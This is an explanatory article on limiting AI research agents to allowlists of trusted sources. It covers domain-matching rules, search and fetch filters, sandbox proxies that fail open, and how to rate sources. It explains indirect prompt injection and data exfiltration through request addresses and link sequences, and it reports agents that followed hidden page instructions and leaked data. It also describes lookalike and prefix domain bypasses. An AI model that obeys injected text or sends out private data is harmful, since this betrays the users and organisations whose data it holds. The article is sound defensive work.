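# Restricting AI agents to trusted sources: what an allowlist protects against and what it costs

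## How agents use the web, and what an allowlist is meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a browser or a program that runs code. In a research task, a user might ask for a comparison of treatments or a shortlist of apartments, and the agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes an answer. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide describes models that can draw on hundreds of sources and may run for tens of minutes on a single request. But almost anyone can publish on the web, so an agent that reads it freely will meet pages that are wrong, and perhaps some written to take control of it. One remedy is an allowlist, a list of permitted sources such as peer-reviewed journals, reference works or named websites. Whoever runs the agent draws up the list, and software blocks everything else. How much this helps depends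 on what the agent sends to the web and receives from it at each step.

### The reading loop

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search feature of the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model cannot open a web page itself, so it outputs a structured request to search for "claude shannon birth date", and the software around it runs the search. The search returns a list of results, each with an address, a title, the date the page was last updated and some of its content. The software adds this list to the context window, the accumulated text from which the model produces its next output. The result here is Shannon's Wikipedia article, which the model uses to answer the question and cites.

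For a harder question, the search results may not be enough, so the model picks a promising one and requests the page. The software then retrieves the full text and adds it to the context. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a typical research paper in PDF form is about 125,000. The model may then search again, request another page, do a calculation or give its final answer. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. OpenAI's research models follow the same cycle, with a separate action for finding a passage within a page.

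The user's words soon make up very little of the context. In the Shannon example, the model took in 6,039 tokens to answer a question of a few words. Newer versions of Anthropic's tools let the model write code that filters results before they enter the context. This saves tokens, but the text that remains still comes from outside sources.

The agent also sends information out on every turn of the loop. Its search queries go to a search provider, and its requests for live pages go to whoever runs each site.

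### Instructions and page text in one stream

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched web page as "a single continuous stream of tokens" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Tags in the stream mark who supplied each part. Models are trained to give the developer's system message priority over the user's message, and to give both priority over anything a tool returns. A model should therefore use a web page as information but not follow instructions in it. However, the model only learns this ranking through training, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone puts text into material an agent will read to make the agent follow their instructions.

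Ye and colleagues measured how much the tags affect a model's internal activity. They took identical passages of web text, wrapped them in each kind of tag, and trained classifiers to detect the tag from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the tags in place, the classifiers identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside tags that marked it as the user's words. The style of a passage had overridden its tag, and an attacker controls only the style. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this kind of confusion, from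 2% where the classifiers measured least to 70% where they measured most.

The order of instructions also affects which ones a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with incompatible instructions. In one trial, instructions from five sources, including the operator, the user and a tool result, each required a different style for field names, and Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. When conflicting pairs of instructions from users, tool results and saved notes were tested in both orders, the Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69 to 89% of the replies that followed either. A fetched page always comes after the question that prompted the search, so its instructions have an advantage on these models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the developer's instruction far more often. The conflicts were harmless ones over formats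 and file locations. The experiment shows that the ranking of sources can be weak, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed against a well-defended product.

Prompt injection may never go away entirely, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats a visitor's entry as an instruction. A language model has no place for such a barrier because it processes all its text in the same way, by predicting the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that outsiders may always be able to misdirect.

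OpenAI is more hopeful about the models. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would. It still designs its products on the assumption that some attacks will get through, and David C similarly recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. An allowlist enforced outside the model is one such limit, and it stays the same even if a page manipulates the model.

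The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the early cases mostly involved people typing hostile prompts into a system themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the version that concerns web agents, which they named indirect prompt injection. In this version, a third party leaves the prompt where the system will retrieve it. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions". They tested the attack on applications they built on GPT-4 with mock search, email and memory tools, and on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in a page open beside it in the browser. In separate tests, Bing Chat gave false summaries of search results and coaxed a tester posing as a journalist into revealing a name. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed such prompts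 directly, but the same kind of text worked when it was inside a page. Because all the tests used prepared material, they showed that the attack was possible but not how common or reliable it would be.

### Three harms

The Shannon article can illustrate all three of the harms that an allowlist might prevent, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

Injected instructions are text, such as a sentence added to an article, that tells AI agents to do something other than answer the user's question. According to OpenAI, early attacks could be this simple, and models often complied. Newer ones look more like the messages that fraudsters send to office workers. One example from 2025 was a polite email about restructuring, which mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside system. It worked half the time in testing. The damage depends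 on the agent's tools and access. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing with text that makes an agent recommend that apartment whatever the user wanted, and an agent with email access that sends out bank statements.

Now suppose that the editor changes Shannon's date of birth instead. The agent does what the user asked and returns a wrong answer. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch this, because there are none to find. False information may mislead a model even when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Laddha and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a wrong answer with a note marked "verified source" overturned 45 to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of the eight models tested. An injection can also produce wrong answers, which OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) lists with data theft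 as the two main consequences of injection. An honest mistake and a planted command can therefore lead to the same error in a report, but they call for different checks, because an honest mistake can appear on a site that no attacker has touched.

The remaining harm is exfiltration, in which private data reaches someone who has no right to it. Web agents often leak data through the request itself. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the full address a visitor requests and commonly logs it. If an agent requests an address with a customer's email added to the end, the site's owner gets the email, and the user may never notice. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide describes a sales agent that can read internal customer records and search the web. The agent opens a page that an attacker has pushed up the search rankings, follows invisible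 instructions on the page, and sends out a customer's record in its next search.

An attack like this needs both a way to influence the agent and an action the attacker can exploit. An allowlist can stop it by keeping the hostile page out of the agent's context or by blocking the outgoing request. Private information can also leak without an attacker. An agent preparing a memo on a confidential merger may put both companies' names into a search query, which reveals them to the search provider.

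### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist is a list of the only sources or destinations an agent may use, and the software refuses all others. A blocklist is a list of forbidden ones, and the software allows the rest. Older texts call an allowlist a "whitelist". One definition of that term in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is a list of things "known to be benign" and approved for use. Most lists for web agents work by domain, the part of a web address such as example.org. Anthropic's search tool accepts either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, and returns an error if a developer supplies both.

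A blocklist, unlike an allowlist, admits sites that nobody has examined, so its maintainers must find and recognise every bad site before an agent gets there. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's SmartScreen, a service that blocks known phishing and malware sites, doubts that anyone can do this for prompt injection. In *AI Injection Attacks*, a post on his blog text/plain, he writes that the set of bad sites "grows by the second" and that a site carrying an injection would very probably go unrecognised today. An injection is harder to spot than a fake bank login page because it may be a single sentence on an otherwise ordinary page. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase that sentence endlessly, so lists of forbidden wording fail too.

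An allowlist blocks unexamined sites by default. If an attacker registers a thousand new domains overnight, the agent will contact none of them, even though nobody has identified them as hostile. But the agent also loses access to every good page that nobody has listed. Lists of approved programs on office computers involved the same trade-off. A US National Security Agency factsheet, *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, cited as an advantage that such a list needs no daily updates about new threats, and as a disadvantage that someone must regularly add and remove entries.

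Lawrence is not much more optimistic about allowlists, partly because no ready-made list of trustworthy sites exists. SmartScreen's closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host phishing, malware or tech scams, but those sites may still be unsafe for an agent to read. Many "known good" sites are also full of comments, posts, advertisements and other content that their operators did not write. The owner of an allowlist doesn't have to recognise bad sites, but does have to judge each admitted site soundly, including what strangers can post there.

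### Source trust and destination trust

Adding a domain to an allowlist usually lets an agent both read what the site publishes and send requests to it, so deciding whether to trust the domain involves two judgements. Source trust is confidence that what the site publishes is accurate, and destination trust is confidence that contacting the site cannot leak private data to an outsider.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, can be a reliable source of information and still be an unsafe place to send private data. For many software projects the copy on github.com is the authoritative one, so an agent has good reason to rely on the project's instructions there. But anyone can open an account and publish under the same domain, so an agent that sends private data to github.com may be giving it to a stranger over a connection the allowlist permits. Docker, whose software runs programs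 in isolation from the rest of a computer, warns that agents could use the user-generated content on github.com as a channel for exfiltrating data. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its coding agent. The network filters in both products check which domain an agent contacts but do not inspect what it sends. Docker's *Policies* advises allowing only "domains you trust with your data", although one of the company's ready-made policies already permits code-hosting sites.

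OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, so requesting it is fairly safe. OpenAI says explicitly that this check does not guarantee anything about the page's content, which may still be misleading or contain harmful instructions.

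An allowlist therefore relies on source trust to protect against false information and on destination trust to protect against leaks through outgoing requests. Injected instructions reach an agent through the pages it reads, and even an accurate publisher's page can contain them, for example in a hostile comment below an article. A hospital that lists a journal's website because the articles are peer-reviewed has good reason to trust those articles as sources. It still has to find out whether readers can post comments beneath them, and who receives the search terms its agent enters on the site.

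## Where the restriction is enforced

Once the hospital has chosen its journals and reference sites, it has to decide which part of the system will apply the list. It could write the list into the agent's instructions, enter it as a setting on the search tool, or load it into a program that controls all of the agent's network traffic. The list blocks different things in each place.

A list in the instructions is a soft preference, which favours some sources but does not exclude the others. It works only as far as the model follows it. Software outside the model enforces a hard restriction, so the model cannot override it. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues for hard restrictions after running a commercial browser agent for a year. An agent that copies customer data into Salesforce, for example, should be able to reach only the customer database and Salesforce. Vardanyan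 considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email or bank accounts, and doesn't expect a model's judgement to do better. The evidence is published attacks on other companies' AI browsers and Vardanyan's own experience, not a controlled comparison.

### Preferences in the prompt

The weakest option is a sentence in the system prompt such as "use only peer-reviewed journals". It makes the model more likely to pick journal articles from the search results, but no software checks whether the agent complies. If the model picks any other site, the software fetches it. Instructions on a hostile page then enter the same context as the system prompt and may override the preference.

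Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own settings. Government agencies that use Claude can write standing instructions for all their staff's conversations, but Anthropic warns that these "are not an enforced restriction". A developer can also use the prompt to make Claude search more or less readily, but Anthropic tells developers to use a separate setting to enforce a maximum number of searches. The software then blocks any search beyond that number.

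ChatGPT's deep research feature lets the user make a site list either a strict limit or a soft preference. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user enters a list of websites and then sees a switch labeled "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search". ChatGPT limits its research to the listed sites when the switch is off, and gives them more weight while also searching the rest of the web when it is on. The user can also interrupt the research to change the sources. The list does not apply to connected apps such as Google Drive, which are available automatically if their own permissions allow.

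Sometimes the user cannot set an allowlist. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version of ChatGPT for verified clinicians in the United States, with a "trusted clinical search" that draws on peer-reviewed studies, public health guidance and clinical guidelines. ChatGPT decides which of these sources to use for each question. The clinician can check the answer's citations afterwards, but this does not limit what the model reads.

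### Filters on search and fetch

A search filter is the weakest of the hard restrictions. When a developer gives Anthropic's search tool a list of allowed domains, the model can still write any query, but Anthropic's servers run the search and return only results from those domains. If no results match, the model receives an empty list and no error message. It gets the same response whether the listed sites don't cover a question or nobody has answered it. The filter doesn't stop the query from reaching the search provider, and it doesn't block hostile text on a listed site.

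Anthropic's *Server tools* gives the rules for matching. An entry for `example.com` also covers its subdomains, such as `docs.example.com`. An entry for `docs.example.com` covers only that subdomain, not `example.com` or `api.example.com`. In a search filter, an entry can also include a path, so `example.com/blog` allows only the pages under that path. An asterisk can stand for any text in the path but not in the domain, so `example.com/*/articles` is valid and `*.example.com` is not.

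An organisation can also set a list that applies to all its developers. A single request can narrow that list but cannot add to it, and Anthropic returns an error if the request conflicts with the list. A developer at the hospital could limit one agent to a single approved journal, but could not give it access to a blog that isn't on the hospital's list.

The developer has to set a separate list for the fetch tool. Before opening a page, the software compares the domain in the address with this list and returns an error to the model if nothing matches. An entry that contains a path never matches a fetch, so putting `example.com/blog` on the list doesn't let the model open even the blog.

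Anthropic's fetch tool has another safeguard that does not depend on the list. As Anthropic described it in June 2026, the tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message, a search result or an earlier page, and refuses any that the model composes. This blocks the simplest leaks, in which the agent adds private data to the end of an address. In July, however, Willison (2026) described a loophole. An attacker could build a site full of generated links, each leading to more links, and instruct the agent to follow a particular sequence. The tool opens each address because it appeared on an earlier page, and the agent's choice of links reveals the data to the site's owner. A domain list blocks this attack too, unless the attacker can publish the links on a listed domain.

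Suppose a developer enters the same three domains on both tools: `nih.gov` (the US National Institutes of Health), `docs.python.org` (the manual for the Python programming language), and `example.com/blog`. The table shows how the matching rules apply to six addresses, assuming each has already appeared in the conversation.

| Address | Allowed in search results? | Can the agent fetch it? | Rule that decides |
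|---|---|---|---|
| `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov/about` | Yes | Yes | `nih.gov` includes all its subdomains |
| `docs.python.org/3/tutorial` | Yes | Yes | The domain matches an entry exactly |
| `www.python.org/downloads` | No | No | An entry for one subdomain does not cover the others |
| `example.com/blog/post-1` | Yes | No | Entries with a path work only for search |
| `docs.python.org.example.net/login` | No | No | The site belongs to `example.net`, which is not on the list |
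| `docs.python.org`, with a Cyrillic "о" in "python" | No | No | A different character makes a different domain |

A developer who adds `nih.gov` to the allowlist to reach PubMed, a database of biomedical research, also allows every other site under that domain. Adding `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov` instead would allow only PubMed.

Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, an entry on a publicly catalogued software flaw, describes a faulty address check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address began with a trusted name, such as `docs.python.org` or `modelcontextprotocol.io`. An attacker could register a name such as `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`, and the agent could contact it without asking the user. A check has to compare domain names from the right-hand end, because the owner of `example.com` controls everything to the left of it.

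Anthropic also warns about lookalike characters, which can let a false domain past a filter. A strict comparison refuses the Cyrillic address in the table unless someone has pasted that address into the list, and a person checking the list would see nothing wrong. Programs also differ in how they convert unusual characters, so a filter could approve one name and the software behind it could open another. Anthropic advises developers to use only plain ASCII characters (the unaccented letters, digits and hyphen of ordinary English domain names) where possible, and to check their lists regularly for any others.

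### A proxy around the agent's environment

Many agents can also run commands on a computer. A filter on the fetch tool will not stop a command such as `curl`, which can download a web page without using that tool. The usual solution is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and send its network traffic through a proxy. The proxy is a separate program that passes on requests to listed hosts and refuses the rest, whichever tool or command made them.

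Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes an allowlist for organisations that run the Claude desktop app through a cloud provider. The same list covers both page fetches, including redirects, and commands such as `curl` or `pip install`, which downloads Python packages. By default the sandbox can reach only the service that runs the model.

The matching rules differ from those for Anthropic's server tools. Here `*.example.com` is valid and covers every subdomain, but not `example.com` itself. In the version for government agencies, Anthropic tells administrators to enter both `example.gov` and `*.example.gov`. If an administrator copied `nih.gov` from a search filter to this list, the agent probably could no longer open PubMed. The app ignores `*.gov`, so an administrator can't admit every US government site with one entry. It also checks only the domain name, not the IP address the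 name leads to.

The proxy controls only traffic that starts inside the sandbox, which leaves a large gap. Web search usually runs on the model provider's servers, so an agent with an empty host list can still search the whole web. Text in the results can carry an injected instruction or a false claim to the model, even though the agent cannot open any pages. To prevent this, the administrator also has to turn off the search tool. The host list also doesn't cover connectors, which let an agent use a particular outside service, such as a company's document store. Docker's *Network policies* tells users to configure connectors separately from the network rules for its agent sandboxes.

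### When the sandbox does not start

A proxy also has to be running, and GitLab, a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, shows what can happen when it isn't. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the company runs its coding agents inside sandbox software from Anthropic. By default, an agent can reach only the machine it runs on, the organisation's own GitLab site and the service that coordinates the agents. Administrators can add up to 500 domains and can turn on a recommended list of well over a hundred, including GitHub and Amazon's file storage. GitLab leaves that list off by default and warns that an agent could send data out through those sites.

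Administrators also choose whether projects may extend the list. In strict mode, GitLab ignores domains that a project adds, though a project can still block more domains. In flexible mode, it merges the project's additions with the administrator's list. Those additions are in a configuration file in the project, so anyone who can change the file can widen the agent's access. GitLab's *Security considerations* recommends requiring approval from named reviewers before any change to the file.

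These settings have no effect if the sandbox cannot start. This can happen when a project uses its own system image without the sandbox software, or when the software lacks the privileges it needs. By default, GitLab then runs the agent without network restrictions, so the agent can reach anything its host machine can. GitLab writes a warning in the job's log, but the job can still finish normally. An administrator who checks only the settings page would still see the list of permitted domains, even though it isn't being enforced.

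GitLab chose this behaviour so that work continues when the sandbox fails. GitLab's incident report *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (June 2026) describes a case where work stopped instead. After a change to the default configuration, new projects with the sandbox on could not start their agents, because the sandbox's proxy did not support a type of connection the agents needed. The problem lasted until GitLab released a fix.

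An organisation can select a checkbox labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead of running without the restriction. Individual projects cannot turn this requirement off. But the check only looks for a command called `srt`, the name of the sandbox program. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command does, so GitLab says the requirement cannot guarantee isolation there. It recommends also restricting traffic on the machine or cluster that runs the job, for example with a firewall, which still works if the sandbox never starts.

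A control "fails open" if its failure removes the restriction and "fails closed" if its failure stops the work. GitLab uses both approaches in the same product. Its restrictions on agents' tools fail closed. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if the service that looks up the tool rules has a persistent error. The documentation for a network list may describe its matching rules in detail, but an organisation also needs to know whether the list fails open or closed.

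### Cached indexes

Even when a proxy works perfectly, each request it permits goes to a live site, whose owner can see the request. A cached index avoids this contact because the agent searches copies of web pages that the operator collected in advance. The search software can return only what is in the index, so the operator decides which sources to allow when collecting the pages. Publishers don't learn what the agent looked up. They also can't show it a different page from the one everyone else saw, unless they had already served a different page to the program that made the copy.

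The copies still contain whatever was on the pages when they were copied, including mistakes and injected instructions. They also go out of date. Whoever runs the index sees the search queries, so a company with confidential questions may want to run its own.

Anthropic's desktop app lets an administrator connect the search tool to a server inside the organisation's network, which could hold copied web pages, internal documents or both. The app sends the server the search terms and gets back titles, addresses and extracts. It uses no more than 10 results and cuts each extract to 600 characters, so an agent that cannot fetch anything would have very little text to work from. To read whole documents, the agent would also need permission to fetch them from an internal host. The search terms stay off the public web, although the company that runs the model still sees them as part of the conversation.

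A cached index differs from the ordinary caching that many web tools use to save time. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, may return an outdated copy of a page, but it also retrieves pages from live sites. The user can therefore get old information and still not be sure that the agent made no outside request.

### Closed corpora and read-only connectors

The strictest design limits the agent's searches to a closed corpus, which is a fixed collection of documents. The agent often reaches the collection through a connector that sends each query to one database and returns the matching records. The model does not supply a web address, so there is no domain to check against an allowlist and there are no lookalike domains to catch. A read-only connector also cannot change or add anything.

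On 1 September 2026, OpenAI released a plugin for clinicians and healthcare organisations with such connectors to nine official sources (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). They include PubMed, the trial register ClinicalTrials.gov, and DailyMed, which publishes official medication labels. Others cover drug names, safety reports, the rules and payments of Medicare (the US public insurance programme mainly for older people), the quality of hospitals and other facilities, and doctors' identification numbers. Because the records are structured, ChatGPT can retrieve a particular field or version, such as a trial's eligibility criteria, instead of searching for a page that mentions it.

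OpenAI's *Using Healthcare Public Data in ChatGPT and Codex* says that all nine connectors are read-only and that none can open a patient's chart. In an organisation, administrators approve each connector separately. According to the help page, the US Food and Drug Administration's safety data includes reports of harm after taking a drug, but it does not show that the drug caused the harm or how often such harm occurs. The page also says that a doctor's identification number does not prove that the doctor has a current licence. The connector determines which database a record comes from, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from the record.

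Read-only access can still expose private information, because the connectors send search queries to public sources. OpenAI therefore tells users not to include names, dates of birth, record numbers or anything else that could identify a patient. This matters more for hospitals that also connect ChatGPT to their patient records, which OpenAI made possible on the same day through Epic, a widely used records system. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* says that this connection is also read-only and cannot change a record, place an order or send a message to a patient. But an agent with both connections could read a patient's chart and put details from it into a PubMed query, sending them outside the hospital without changing anything in either system.

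Adding trusted connectors also does not turn an open agent into a closed one. ChatGPT for Clinicians already had its own clinical search and deep research before the nine sources were added. To close the corpus, the administrator has to remove the other routes to the web. In Anthropic's desktop app, this means turning off both search and fetch and leaving the host list empty. The agent can then read local files, run code on them and use the connectors the organisation has set up, but it has no other way to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. For agents that run on Anthropic's platform, Anthropic's *Tools* describes a setting that turns off every built-in tool by default, so that the developer enables each one by name.

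The connectors that remain need the same scrutiny as entries on an allowlist. OpenAI's deep research uses only the read functions of connected apps, even when an app also has write functions. Without a limit like that, an agent that has read a hostile document might post private data to a shared folder or send it in a message, and the organisation's empty host list would not stop it.

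## How a list of trusted sources is drawn up and kept current

The hospital has to decide which journals, agencies and reference works go on the list that its filter or proxy enforces. It can draw on several existing marks of quality, such as peer review and published reliability ratings, but each leaves out something important.

### What the usual criteria certify

In peer review, other researchers in the field examine a paper before a journal accepts it. They usually judge the manuscript without repeating the experiment, so a peer-reviewed result can still be wrong. Some journals also claim to review papers but publish almost anything for a fee. A rule that demands peer review also excludes good material that never goes through it. Wikipedia's perennial sources list rates Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, as generally reliable because of its editorial board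 and guidelines, though it isn't peer-reviewed. Under such a rule, the hospital would lose that site and official drug labels.

Editorial control means that a publisher's staff check material before it appears and correct it afterwards. It gives readers someone to hold responsible for errors, but the checks often differ between news reports and opinion columns on the same site.

An official website is the authority on what its institution has decided, such as the text of a law, but it isn't necessarily accurate about anything else. English Wikipedia's editors, for example, generally prohibit citing several Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media outlets.

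When a medical society endorses a guideline, the hospital learns that the profession accepts it, which may be the standard its doctors already have to meet. The endorsement covers only that guideline, not the rest of the site, and the society may have interests of its own. Membership of a press association is a weaker sign. Some news publishers post a machine-readable file naming the associations they belong to, which helps software tell a real local newspaper from an imitation but doesn't show that the paper's stories are accurate.

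Popularity is the easiest criterion to apply, since rankings such as Tranco combine several measures of web traffic for millions of sites. But traffic doesn't measure whether a site is trustworthy. A popularity cut-off would also remove many pages that AI search tools now use. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six such tools with Google and Bing. The AI tools favoured less popular domains, and 37% of all the domains in the results appeared only in those from the AI tools.

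Published reliability ratings come closest to a ready-made list. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* score more than 35,000 news sources from 0 to 100. The company applies nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* treats sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. According to *Decoding the News Media Diet of Disinformation Spreaders*, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates a whole domain after reviewing several of its headlines and stories. Both organisations therefore assess a publisher's habits, not individual articles. MBFC covers only news sites, so it would be little help to a hospital choosing between journals.

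### Wikipedia's perennial sources

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors have kept a public list of source ratings since 2018. The page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, covers only sources that editors have repeatedly argued about, so an excellent journal that nobody has questioned may be missing. Editors sort the sources into five categories.

| Category | Guidance to editors | Example | Does software block links? |
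|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The publisher has a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy | *The New York Times* | No |
| Marginally reliable | Editors have not agreed, or the answer depends on the circumstances | *National Review* | No |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, and never use for information about a living person | *The Daily Wire* | No |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial statements about the source itself | *Daily Mail* | No |
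| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually through spam links | Natural News | Yes |

Most of the list is therefore a preference that the software doesn't enforce. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page explains that an editor can still technically add a deprecated source, while a link to a blacklisted one produces an error message. Even so, the median lifespan of citations to a source falls by more than two-thirds after editors deprecate or blacklist it.

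Wikipedia editors settle a source's category by discussion on a public noticeboard. Deprecating a source requires a formal request for comment in which participants reach a consensus. The *Daily Mail* became the first deprecated source in 2017, after editors cited poor fact-checking and fabrication. Opponents argued that the paper was reliable on some subjects.

Many entries apply only to certain topics or dates. Editors rate the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They rate CNET, a technology site, separately for three periods, from generally reliable before October 2020 to generally unreliable from November 2022. A company that copied the list into a domain filter would have to turn each of these entries into a yes or no.

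Anyone who disagrees with a rating can start a new discussion. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors deprecated the broadcaster 112 Ukraine in 2019 as one of a batch of sites linked to Russian disinformation. In 2020 someone pointed out that nobody had discussed it by name, and a new debate produced a rough consensus that it was generally unreliable. Ratings are harder to reverse when editors have debated a source many times. According to Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, a challenge to a source on the perennial list is much less likely to succeed than a challenge to one discussed only once.

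Old ratings are a problem. On the talk page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list, an editor complained that nobody had discussed some entries for five or even ten years, and that some debates had involved only a few people. The list at least shows the year of the latest discussion beside each entry, so readers can see which ratings are old.

### How far raters agree

A company could instead buy or download ratings from professionals, but its allowlist might depend on which professionals it chose. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Experts with quite different criteria mostly ranked sites in a similar order.

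Raters that rank sites in a similar order can still produce very different allowlists. Lin and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied NewsGuard's pass mark of 0.60 to the other sets. Of the domains rated by a group of professional fact-checkers, 80% fell below it, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news outlets. Part of this gap comes from the choice of sites, since the fact-checkers had rated only 60 domains and most of them were poor. But the raters also disagree about individual sites. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, would pass with its scores of 0.75 from MBFC and 0.60 from Ad Fontes, but fail with its 0.38 in an academic set and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

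Combining the ratings reduces the influence of any one rater. Lin and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically and calculated a single score for each domain. These scores captured about 68% of the variation across the ratings. They acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the combined score. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* also merge several lists, but only from raters who have committed to non-partisanship and whose ratings other reputable sources use.

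Language models could rate far more sites than people can. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models the names of 7,523 news domains and asked them to score each one's credibility. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with combined expert ratings, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. Larger models more often declined to rate a site they didn't know, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

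*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models judge the reliability of news sites, as a model would have to when drawing up an allowlist. It compared their verdicts on the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites with NewsGuard's. The models caught 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites, but Llama 4 Maverick also rejected 35% of the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. Reliable right-leaning outlets were mistakenly rejected more than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate the vocabulary of right-wing politics with misinformation.

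*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports closer agreement with experts for three models rating 47 American and German outlets. However, its only expert source was MBFC, and one model sometimes named MBFC when explaining a rating, so it may have been repeating published ratings from its training data. All these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Asking models more specific questions may also help. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* proposes turning professional fact-checkers' criteria into separate prompts and combining the answers.

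### Where to draw the line

A list of trusted sources is a classifier with a threshold. Each candidate site gets a score, and sites at or above a minimum go on the list. The scores are imperfect, so some bad sites score well and some good ones score badly. Raising the minimum therefore removes good sites as well as bad ones.

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 candidate sites, 700 good and 300 bad.

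| Minimum score (invented) | Good sites admitted | Bad sites admitted | Bad sites as a share of the list | Good sites lost per additional bad site removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% | – |
| 40 | 665 | 120 | 15% | 0.2 |
| 60 | 560 | 45 | 7% | 1.4 |
| 80 | 350 | 12 | 3% | 6.4 |
| 90 | 140 | 3 | 2% | 23.3 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Setting a minimum of 40 removes 180 bad sites and only 35 good ones, which is a worthwhile trade. Raising the minimum from 80 to 90 removes only nine more bad sites, along with 210 good ones.

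Where to stop depends on how much worse it is to admit a bad site than to lose a good one. If the hospital considers one bad site as harmful as the loss of ten good ones, it should stop at 80, because the next step loses 23 good sites for each bad one it keeps out. If the ratio is three to one, it should stop at 60. An agent that suggests drug doses may justify a stricter list than one that summarises local news.

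This calculation treats every good site as equally valuable, which is rarely true. A rejected site may be the only one that covers a rare disease. Good sites from one kind of publisher may also be rejected more often, as right-leaning outlets were in the tests by Loru and colleagues.

### Domain, section or document

Raters mostly score whole domains because checking every page is impractical. Lin and colleagues accept that this is less precise, since the quality of what a domain publishes is rarely, if ever, uniform. Low-quality sites, for example, often reprint sound reports from agencies such as the Associated Press.

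A trustworthy site can also have an unreliable section. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, publishes opinion pieces from the general public separately from its own reporting. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had experts review the sources behind an AI service's answers, and every Vísir page the experts marked as untrustworthy was one of these opinion pieces. A list could leave out such a section if it has its own path in the web address and the software can match paths.

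Preprint servers are harder to divide. bioRxiv, for example, publishes manuscripts before peer review, and only some later appear in journals. They all share one domain, and their addresses don't show which are sound. If the hospital lists the server, its agent will read unreviewed papers. If it doesn't, the agent has to wait for the journal version, which may be behind a paywall. Large academic publishers pose a similar problem when they host journals of very different standards on one domain.

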